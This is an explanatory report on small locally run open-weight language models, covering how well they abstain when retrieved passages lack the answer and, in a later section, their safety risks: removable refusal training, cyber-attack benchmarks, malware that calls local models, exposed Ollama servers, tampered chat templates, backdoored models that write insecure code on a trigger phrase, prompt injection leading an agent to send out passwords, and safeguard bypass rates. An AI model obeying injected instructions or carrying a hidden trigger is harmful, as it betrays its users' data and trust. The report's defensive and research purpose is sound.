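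If a document fits in memory, the user can skip the search and paste in all of it. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) compared the two approaches on 150 answerable questions about research papers. With Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B, pasting in the whole document scored 0.07 points higher on quality than the best search method, and the gap was wider for two larger models. When the search missed the right passage, models often declined to answer questions whose answers were in the document.

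### When the passages lack the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates search failures from the model's failures to use the passages it is given. It calls passages sufficient if they contain enough information for a definite, plausible answer. A rater can judge this without knowing the right answer, so sufficient passages can still be false. The best rater in the study, Gemini 1.5 Pro, matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

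Adding passages made the leading models of the time less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without passages and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. When the passages were insufficient, Gemma 2 27B, which fits on a consumer card at 4 bits, gave more false answers than the hosted models on two of three datasets.

*DeclineCraft* found the opposite effect in newer models. It has 700 questions that the wiki pages answer and 300 about things added to the game after the pages' cut-off date. Across 27 models, passages raised the average rate of correct abstention from 17% to 56%. The results probably differ because Claude and Gemini started out abstaining on most questions, whereas the models in *DeclineCraft* seldom abstained until they had passages that lacked the item asked about.

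The table shows local models with reasoning turned off. The first three columns give correct abstentions on the 300 unanswerable questions, and the last gives accuracy on the 700 answerable ones.

| Model | No passages | Five passages | Up to two more searches | Accuracy with five passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 6% | 83% | 76% | 70% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 15% | 81% | 68% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26% | 57% | 39% | 54% |
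| Qwen3-4B | 27% | 51% | 40% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (edge case) | 19% | 46% | 37% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2% | 36% | 20% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23% | 35% | 33% | 64% |

Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B had similar net scores on AA-Omniscience, and neither often admits ignorance without passages. When given passages, however, Gemma correctly abstains more than twice as often as Qwen. Gemma 4 26B-A4B also labelled the replies in this test, which could favour its own family, but it agreed with the majority of human annotators on 96% of a sample of 70.

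Qwen3.5 models often deny that the thing in the question exists. *DeclineCraft* counts this as a failure, because something can exist in the current game even if its page is missing. When asked about copper horse armor, Qwen3 32B replied that it "is not a recognized item in the game" and would give no protection. The item exists and gives 4 points.

Searching more times made most models worse at abstaining and hardly more accurate. Retrieving ten passages instead of five also lowered abstention on average, as did a more elaborate search that rewrote the question and reordered the results. With one search, gpt-oss-120b correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube. After more searches, it found a page on the Magma Cube and treated the two as the same creature.

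Reasoning had no consistent effect once models had passages. It raised Qwen3-8B's correct abstentions from 35% to 63% and lowered Gemma 4 31B's from 83% to 65%.

### Passages that nearly answer, or answer wrongly

A passage that comes close to the answer misleads a model more than an irrelevant one. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) asked multiple-choice questions such as which disease the drug lovastatin treats. The answer is familial hyperlipidemia, but some passages named only the broader family, hyperlipidemia. Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 84% of questions when the passage named neither the answer nor its broader family, and 55% when it named the family. Its wrong answers rose from 2.5% to 18%.

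To rule out differences between the questions as the cause, the researchers edited 130 passages that did contain the answer. Models abstained 17 percentage points less often when the edit replaced the disease's name with that of its disease family than when it deleted the whole sentence. Neither a 14-billion-parameter model nor an explicit instruction to abstain on such passages solved the problem.

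Setiawan planted false answers in the passages given to Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model received five passages. One had a wrong name, year or number in place of the right one, and the other four did not contain the answer. The first column below shows how often the models answered in this test, where any answer counts as a failure. The second shows how often they answered when all five passages supported the right answer.

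| Approach | Answered, one passage false | Answered, passages sound |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58% | 92% |
| Told to abstain if information is missing | 42% | 79% |
| Told to reason about this first | 38% | 79% |
| Answer compared with one from memory | 13% | 33% |
| Passages compared with an answer from memory | 14% | 55% |

With the instruction to abstain, the same models answered at most 1% of questions when the evidence was missing rather than false. The instruction makes a model check whether the passages contain an answer, and a passage with a false answer passes that check. Comparing the passages with what the model learned in training catches many false ones, but small models retain so little that the comparison also discards many good answers.

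Contradictory or ambiguous text is hard for much larger models too. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) altered reliable passages to introduce such faults, then asked models to refuse to answer and give the reason. The best of more than 30 models did this correctly 73% of the time with single passages and 47% with several documents, and larger models were not reliably better. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) proposes a classifier that screens out distracting passages before they reach the language model. Its small size would suit a home computer's limited memory.

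### A question about a lease

Suppose a tenant pastes in a lease and asks, "How long does the landlord have to return my deposit?" The lease sets the deposit at \$1,500, lets the landlord deduct the cost of damage, and requires 30 days' notice before the tenant leaves, but it gives no deadline for returning the deposit. The model replies, "The landlord must return your deposit within 30 days." This is plausible because many places have similar rules, and the tenant can't tell from the reply that the deadline isn't in the lease.

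Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested this kind of gap with three-part questions on subjects such as visas and university admission, where the supplied text often covered only some parts. Llama 3.1 8B, running locally, made unsupported claims about 90% of the missing parts. One more sentence in the prompt, which told it to answer only from the text and point out any gaps, cut this to 6%. The cost was small: the model withheld 7% of the answers that the text did contain. For the lease, the line could be:

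"Use only the lease. If it does not answer the question, reply 'The lease does not cover this.'"

The same kind of instruction makes models decline more answerable questions when a search supplies the text. In a side test in *DeclineCraft*, a strict prompt made open-weight models decline 93% to 99% of unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of answerable ones. The models received only one passage per question, and it was the intended one for fewer than half of the answerable questions, so poor search results caused many of the mistaken refusals.

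The tenant can ask the model to copy out the sentence that supports its answer, then search the lease for that sentence. The search won't find an invented clause. But the model might copy the real clause about 30 days' notice, which contains the right number but applies to something else, so the tenant still has to read the sentence and compare it with the question.

Neither the prompt nor the check reliably catches a reply that overstates the text, such as "The landlord will deduct the cost of damage" where the lease has "may". Mohammadi found this to be the main remaining fault. One language-model judge found unsupported additions in 8% of the parts that the text covered, and a stronger judge found them in 19%. Mohammadi's own labels agreed with the two judges on only 20 and 22 of 30 parts, so the true rate is uncertain. The check also cannot detect an amendment that the tenant forgot to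 paste in.

### Whether a small model searches when it should

The answer "The lease does not cover this" is correct, but local law may set a deadline, which a model with a search tool could look for. The model outputs a query, and the program runs the search and adds the results to the prompt. With web search, the query leaves the computer, so it should not contain private details.

The model first has to recognize that it needs to search. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked models to describe 500 people and things mentioned in real chats. The models described each one without search, with compulsory search, and when free to choose whether to search. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 1.

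| Model | No search | Always search | Own choice | How often it chose to search | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 100% | 0.83 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0% | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 92% | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 56% | 0.88 |

Searching would have improved roughly half to three fifths of the answers. Mistral never searched, and Llama always did. Qwen3-30B-A3B searched about as often as it should have, but did no better than when it was made to search every time, so it must often have searched on the wrong questions. For factual questions like these, a local user loses nothing on average by making the program always search.

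Models are no better at choosing when to use a tool in mathematics, where the tool does the calculating. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, had Qwen3-8B attempt each problem 1,024 times without tools to measure how often it could solve the problem alone. When it had tools, it made an average of 2.2 calls on problems it nearly always solved without them, and often made none on problems it almost never solved.

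Wu and colleagues trained probes on models' activations that generally predicted the need for a tool more accurately than the models' own reports. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found a strong signal of this need in the activations, even in models that failed when told to reason about the decision first. Developers can also train a model to make this decision. *CoBRA* (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer the same questions with and without retrieval and trained it on the difference, which improved its accuracy and its use of the tool. But the result depends on the training examples. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that filtering the refusals in public training data one way taught a small model not to call tools, and filtering them the other way taught it not to decline.

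Search can also make a model more likely to answer questions that have no answer, though the size of this effect depends heavily on the model. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. With search, Hermes3-3B's accuracy on answerable questions rose from 35% to 54%, but the share of unanswerable questions it declined to answer fell from 61% to 28%. For Mistral-Small-24B, accuracy rose 11 points and the share declined fell only 1 point.

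### When documents are the better remedy

Documents help most when they contain the answer and the model has not stored it. In *DeclineCraft*, Qwen3-4B scored 12% from memory and 60% when given five passages, a gain that no abstention prompt or threshold can produce. Gemma 4 31B, with about eight times as many parameters, scored 33% from memory.

Users still need to check the answers. Across all 1,000 questions, Gemma 4 31B was right about two thirds of the time when it didn't abstain. Qwen3.5-27B is more accurate on answerable questions but abstains less often on unanswerable ones, and only about 61% of its answers were right. Neither is accurate enough for a user who needs 75% of answers to be right. To improve accuracy, Joren and colleagues combined a rating of whether the passages are sufficient with the model's confidence in its answer. For Gemma 2 27B, this raised accuracy at strict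 cut-offs by more than 10 percentage points on one dataset but made no difference on another, where the model got only 18% right.

Documents do little to help when a question leaves out necessary information. In the study by Xie and colleagues, search lowered the average abstention rate on such questions from 28% to 22%. If a user asks about a prednisone dose for their dog without giving its weight, no article can supply that weight, so prompting the model to ask for missing details remains the better remedy.

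Passages can also make a small model get questions wrong that it would otherwise answer correctly. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) found that models with up to 7 billion parameters lost 42% to 64% of their correct answers when passages were added. When the passages contained the answer, these models failed to extract it at least 85% of the time. That is much worse than Qwen3-4B's result in *DeclineCraft*, so the failure rate must depend heavily on the model and the questions. Before using a model this small with documents, it helps to ask it about the same 50 well-known facts with and without passages, and count how many right answers become wrong.

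## Safety consequences of models anyone can run

If a hosted model helps criminals or gives dangerous advice, its provider can suspend users, add a filter or withdraw the model, but nobody can do that to a model people have already downloaded. Little misuse of models that fit on a consumer card has been documented so far. The danger to the owners, many of whom leave their machines open to strangers, is better documented.

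### What changes without a provider

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how developers of closed models can detect misuse, improve their safeguards as weaknesses emerge, control who has access, and withdraw the model. Releasing the weights permanently ends those options, because copies can run on private systems that nobody monitors. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) notes that this is why companies with closed models spend so much on preventing the theft of their weights.

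A US order barring foreign users in June 2026 shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, because Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). No such order could shut down a copy of Qwen3.8-27B on a home computer.

Faults also stay in old copies. Google corrected its Gemma 4 chat template in July 2026, but a copy downloaded in June keeps the old template until its owner replaces it. Many owners don't update for a long time. *Silent Brothers*, a study by the security company SentinelOne's research arm, SentinelLABS, found that the most common model families in internet scans were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2, the last two of which date from 2024.

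Whoever holds the weights can also remove a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

SentinelLABS points out that thousands of people run these models but depend on a handful of developers to release them. A developer's decision about what to release is therefore the last point at which anyone can control a model for all its users.

### How far the cyber findings apply to small models

Researchers have measured hacking more thoroughly than any other form of misuse. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used an index of cyber ability from Epoch AI. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier.

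In July, AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months using the previous version, GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. The simulated network had no active defenders, so these results probably overstate what the models could do against a well-protected company.

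Neither lag applies directly to models that fit on a consumer card, because the GLM-5 models are far too large for one. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent figure for small models. On general ability, the best open models that fit on one card are roughly eight months further behind the frontier than the best open models of any size. If the same is true of cyber ability, small models would be 14 or 15 months behind the frontier. The real gap may be wider, because an attack is a long task with many dependent steps, and Qwen3.8-27B completed only 6% of the tasks on the newer command-line test.

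### Demonstrations, incidents and forecasts

*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with GLM-5.3, a very large open model. Mozilla publishes security fixes for its Firefox browser before they reach users. GLM-5.3 worked out the faults from the published fixes and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about \$1,000 each. Opening a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer, though an actual attacker would still have to get people to visit the page.

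In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had discovered PromptLock, which it called the first AI-powered ransomware. PromptLock used the small model gpt-oss-20b, through Ollama, to write its scripts. It turned out to be a research prototype from New York University, and no criminal is known to have used it.

The clearest real incident of misuse is from July 2025. Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, found malware in emails to government officials and linked it, with moderate confidence, to the Russian hacking group APT28. The malware, LameHug, used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to write the commands that collected information and documents from the victim's computer. That model is small enough to run on a consumer GPU, but the attackers used it through Hugging Face's online service rather than locally, so the service could have cut them off.

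Fraud with local models is harder to document. *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026), a security practitioner's review of the evidence, found that attackers use AI to improve phishing messages, clone websites and carry out parts of attacks. As of September, there was little sign that they commonly used it to discover new vulnerabilities, perhaps because old ones still work well enough. None of this evidence identifies which models the attackers ran.

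The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that local misuse is rare. Much of what the public knows about criminal use of AI comes from providers examining their own logs, and they have no logs for a model running on a criminal's own computer. SentinelLABS found at least 201 open servers, out of about 175,000, with a standard instruction to ignore safety rules. This is not a count of criminals, because SentinelLABS could see only some servers' instructions and owners may have other reasons for using that instruction.

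Forecasts of serious harm have been neither confirmed nor disproved. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it warned that the consequences could be severe if the model's hacking ability spread to people who would not use it safely. Lambert (2026) treats this warning as a testable prediction in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. In early autumn, more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert saw little public evidence of change and argued that releasing Mythos's weights would have sped up existing trends without causing a disaster.

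A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, called "Black October", then strained the people who respond to cyberattacks. At the end of the month, Lambert still largely held to the argument, but was more nervous and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. The rise in disclosures may partly reflect defenders using AI to find more vulnerabilities, and Lambert does not trace it to open models, let alone small ones.

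### What a small model adds

The risk from releasing a model depends on what it lets people do that they couldn't already do. Someone who wants help with an attack can search the web, use a hosted model or rent a much larger open one. In AISI's tests, a simulated attack that used 100 million tokens cost about \$1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with \$85 with Claude Opus. At DeepSeek's price, an attacker would save little money by running a weaker model at home.

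A local model gives attackers the same privacy and independence that honest users want, because no provider can see their prompts or cut off their access. This matters most for easy, repetitive work that a small model can do well enough, such as writing thousands of personal-sounding phishing emails.

Small models probably help an attacker less when the attack requires obscure technical facts. They store few such facts and often make up an answer, and attackers have as much trouble as other users telling which answers are wrong. Giving the model documents that contain the facts helps, but the attacker must already have those documents.

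To test a worst case before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a determined misuser might. Even then, the model did not reach the level that OpenAI's safety policy classes as "High" in either area. This is reassuring about gpt-oss-20b, which is much smaller. But OpenAI was testing its own model, and the result is more than a year old and provides little evidence about Qwen4-35B-A3B or other recent models.

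### Wrong advice with no one to correct it

Most harm from small models may be unintentional. A tenant who trusts a lease deadline the model invented can lose money, and a pet owner who trusts an invented dose can harm the animal. Hosted models make such mistakes too, but a provider that learns of a dangerous answer can change its model or instructions for all users the same day. The provider may also notice that hundreds of people have received the same bad advice, whereas a mistake made on a user's own computer is not recorded anywhere else.

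A model that gives correct medical answers on its own can still fail to help the people using it. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked them what was wrong and what to do. Working alone, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people without them, partly because users often left out important details. The study tested hosted models and large open ones. A small model that seldom prompts users for missing information is unlikely to do better.

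Programmers often install free software packages that a model recommends, but models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker who notices a commonly invented name can publish a harmful package under it. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2024), which tested models that are now old, found that on average 21.7% of the packages recommended by open models did not exist, compared with 5.2% for commercial models. Users can prevent the problem by looking up each package before installing it.

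Security advice also goes out of date. A model from 2024 may recommend a software version in which researchers have since found a serious security flaw, and it will keep doing so as long as someone runs it. To get current advice, the user has to give the model access to search or an up-to-date document.

### Servers left open to the internet

Ollama runs as a server that other programs can send requests to. The person running it can open it to other devices by changing one setting. If the computer is also reachable from the internet, strangers can use the model, because Ollama does not require a password by default.

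SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,108 such servers in 130 countries over 293 days. A little over 30% were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026).

| What the scans found | Share of servers |
|---|---|
| Appeared only once | 36% |
| Appeared more than 100 times | 13% |
| Offered models that can call tools | 48% |
| Had a model in the Q4_K_M format | 48% |
| Offered a model that accepts images | 22% |

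The total overstates how many servers are open at any one time, because most appeared only briefly and a home connection's address can change. About 23,000 servers persisted. The most common models had 8 to 14 billion parameters, so many of these servers run models suited to a consumer GPU.

A stranger who finds an unprotected AI server can use it to write spam or phishing messages while the owner pays for the electricity. In January 2026 the company Pillar Security described a campaign in which attackers searched for such servers, including ones running Ollama, and sold access to them.

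A server is more dangerous if its model can use tools, because it may be able to read files or run programs. A stranger could then ask it to summarise private documents. SentinelLABS considers this the most serious risk it found. If the server is in someone's home, any attack that passes through it appears to come from that household.

*Bleeding Llama* (2026), by the data security company Cyera, describes a flaw in the program Ollama that let an attacker with network access read parts of the server's memory, including other people's conversations and the keys to online accounts. Cyera estimated that about 300,000 servers were exposed. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) reports that the flaw affects versions before 0.17.1. Neither article gives evidence that criminals used the flaw.

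SentinelLABS says a new Ollama installation accepts requests only from the same computer, while Cyera says it accepts them from any network. They may be describing different installations, since Ollama's official container image uses the more open setting. Owners should check their setting, keep Ollama up to date and block its port, 11434, at the router or firewall. Those who need access from elsewhere can use a private network, as McNulty and Copeland do at Caktus, or put a login in front of the server. Owners whose server was open before the update should also replace any passwords and keys stored on it.

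### Tampered files and powerful agents

Thousands of people upload modified or quantized models, and a downloaded file can be harmful. Some older formats can contain program code that runs when the model loads. The safetensors format prevents this by storing only the numbers and a description of them. GGUF, the format llama.cpp and Ollama use, also has no place for ordinary program code, but it contains the chat template, and a tampered template could add hidden instructions to every conversation. A faulty or malicious file can also trigger a bug in the program that reads it, which is another reason to keep that program updated.

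The safest source for a model is its developer or a well-known publisher of quantized files. Comparing the file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one on the download page shows whether the file changed during the download, but not whether the publisher is honest. Users also can't easily detect a model whose training gave it a hidden harmful behavior, such as writing insecure code when a certain phrase appears, because the file looks normal and the model behaves well on ordinary tests.

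An agent can do damage even without a tampered file. If it reads a web page or email containing an instruction to send all passwords to some address, it may treat that text as a request from its user, which is called prompt injection. A small model can also delete the wrong files without any attacker if it misreads a folder name.

An agent should have access only to what the task requires, and should ask before it deletes, sends or buys anything. Caktus runs agents with unrestricted permissions only in virtual machines (simulated computers) that have no access to client code, client data or live systems. A home user can do the same with free software and a copy of the relevant files.

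### The benefits of open release

People choose local models for privacy and independence, which depend on the same lack of outside control. These benefits matter most to people with few alternatives, such as a journalist who can't send leaked documents to a company, or someone in a country where the leading providers offer no service.

Research depends heavily on open weights because only the developer of a closed model can train a probe on its activations, compare its saved copies from each stage of training, or measure how quantization affects its confidence. Most of the evidence on how to make small models admit uncertainty would not exist if developers had kept their weights private. AISI's own safety researchers use open weights for some of their work.

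Open models also put pressure on prices. Any company can host an open model, so its developer can't charge much more than the computing costs. In AISI's tests, on tasks that both models could reliably solve, GLM-5.2 cost \$6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost \$15.17.

Models that could help attackers can also improve security. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes GLM-5.3 as a cheaper way for companies to look for faults in their own systems. A small model can't search as well, but a company can run it on its own computers to check confidential code it would never send to a provider.

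### Filtering the training data

A developer can leave dangerous knowledge out of a model instead of training the model to refuse to share it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and, for some of them, removed material related to biological weapons from the training text.

The filtered models had much less knowledge of the subject but did as well as the others on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. Filtering was more than ten times as effective at resisting this as safeguards added after pretraining. These models are easily small enough to run on a consumer card, so the result applies directly to local use.

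A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt or gives the model a search tool. Filtering is better suited to subjects that are fairly separate from everything else. A developer could hardly remove all knowledge of hacking, because a model needs much of the same knowledge to write secure programs. Filtering also can't help with models that are already public.

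OpenAI removed hazardous biological material from the training text of its gpt-oss models. To find out whether another small model was filtered similarly, users often have to rely on what its developer chose to publish.

### Releasing a model in stages

Developers can also give a model to trusted partners before releasing it to everyone. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to a limited group in mid-August 2026, and by late September anyone could download it.

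Such a delay gives defenders time to repair their systems. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that selected defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software after Anthropic gave them early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model. Z.ai's delay was much shorter and didn't fix the weak safeguards. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues bypassed these safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models.

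*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes choosing among several levels of openness for each model, based on a risk assessment. A model that proved safe could be fully open, while a riskier one might be available only to approved researchers or through a hosted service.

Staged release makes less difference for small models. By the time a 30-billion-parameter model reaches a given ability, larger open models have usually had it for months, so a few weeks' delay gives defenders little extra time. The risk assessment is still worthwhile, because a small model could be unusually strong in one dangerous area.

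### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, but the duties are lighter for models released under a free and open-source licence. The licence must let people use, change and share the model. Apache 2.0 qualifies, but a licence that bans commercial use does not. The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, and can't charge for the model.

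Developers of such models don't have to give regulators and other companies detailed technical documentation, but they still need a policy for complying with copyright law and must publish a summary of the training data. The lighter rules don't apply if a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of any such model, open or closed, must test it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect it against theft.

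A common estimate of training compute is:

calculations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Alibaba reported training its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. With that amount of text, models of three different sizes would come out as follows:

| Model | Training compute | Share of the 10²⁵ threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 27 billion parameters | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 58% |
| Mixture-of-experts, 3 billion active | 6.5 × 10²³ | 6% |
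| Dense, 0.6 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ | 1% |

All three fall below the systemic-risk threshold. They exceed 10²³ training operations, the level at which the European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a language model as general-purpose, so their developers have the basic duties. A dense 27-billion-parameter model would reach the systemic-risk threshold at about 62 trillion tokens, which is now plausible. The total also includes later training and the computing used to generate synthetic training text, so a small model that learned from a large one may be closer to the threshold than this formula suggests. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

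People who run a model at home for private purposes have no duties under the Act. Someone who fine-tunes a model takes on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than about a third of the original training compute, which no home computer could do. But a business that uses a local model to screen job applicants, for example, must follow the rules for high-risk systems, however open the model is.

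### The position in the United States and China

The US has no general restriction on releasing open weights. In a 2024 report, the US telecommunications agency, NTIA, weighed the benefits of closer cooperation with allies against the danger that foreign militaries would adapt American models, and recommended monitoring the risks instead of restricting releases. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, but exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew these controls in May 2025.

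The current administration's plan for testing new models also leaves out open ones. A June 2026 executive order led to a voluntary system in which the government tests advanced models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three people familiar with the plan, that it would not cover open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) says the exemption covers models from US companies and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

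Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, says that open models could later lose their exemption from review if their abilities improve sharply. This is unlikely to affect models for consumer GPUs soon, because the reviews are meant for models with the most advanced hacking abilities.

US government support for open models is uneven. The Department of Energy has an initiative to promote them, but they are not on the White House's list of 15 technologies critical to national security (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*).

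A change in Chinese policy could matter more to local users, because many of the best small models come from China. In October 2026 Beijing announced draft export controls, which CNAS sees as a possible move away from openness. Even strict controls could not take Qwen4-35B-A3B away from people who already have it, but the controls could prevent or delay its successors.

### The arguments over restricting release

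Supporters of restrictions emphasise that a release can't be undone. AISI calls the risk of misuse from highly capable open models persistent and irreversible. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that governments are promoting open models while leaving serious risks largely unaddressed. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, says the usual argument for open-source software doesn't apply to these models, because community inspection generally makes ordinary code more secure, while access to a model's weights makes its safeguards easier to remove. It also warns that Europe would exchange one dependency for another if it relied on Chinese open models. None of these arguments requires a ban on every open model, and AISI itself recommends combining measures in training, safeguards, audits and access.

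Opponents of restricting open models doubt that restrictions by one country would work. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, accepts that users can remove safeguards and that no one can recall a released model. But Hedlin argues that if the US banned open models, people around the world would use Chinese ones, and American researchers would have less influence over the safety of those models. Hedlin wants the US government to promise payment to American developers whose open models meet performance and safety standards, and to favour such models in its own purchasing. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that closing American models would not secure the country's lead, because innovation is now too widely spread.

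Microsoft (2026) argues in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, that open models widen access to AI, encourage competition and give people more control over the technology they depend on. Microsoft sells computing services that customers use to run open models, so it has a commercial interest in their success, as Anthropic does in the success of closed models.

The disagreement depends largely on how much a particular model adds to what attackers can already do. Today's small models seem to add very little, and banning them would deprive many people of privacy and researchers of the models they mainly study. Hedlin's point about other countries is also strongest for small models, because they are relatively cheap to train and many companies could replace one that disappeared.

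The case for restricting the largest open models is stronger, and smaller models tend to gain their abilities later. If the eight-month gap between the best open models and the best local ones held for hacking, a model with GLM-5.3's abilities could fit on a consumer card around April 2027. Matching it on long tasks may take considerably longer. But defenders have a reason to fix the faults GLM-5.3 can find while attackers still need much more expensive hardware to run it, or a hosting company that can refuse them service.
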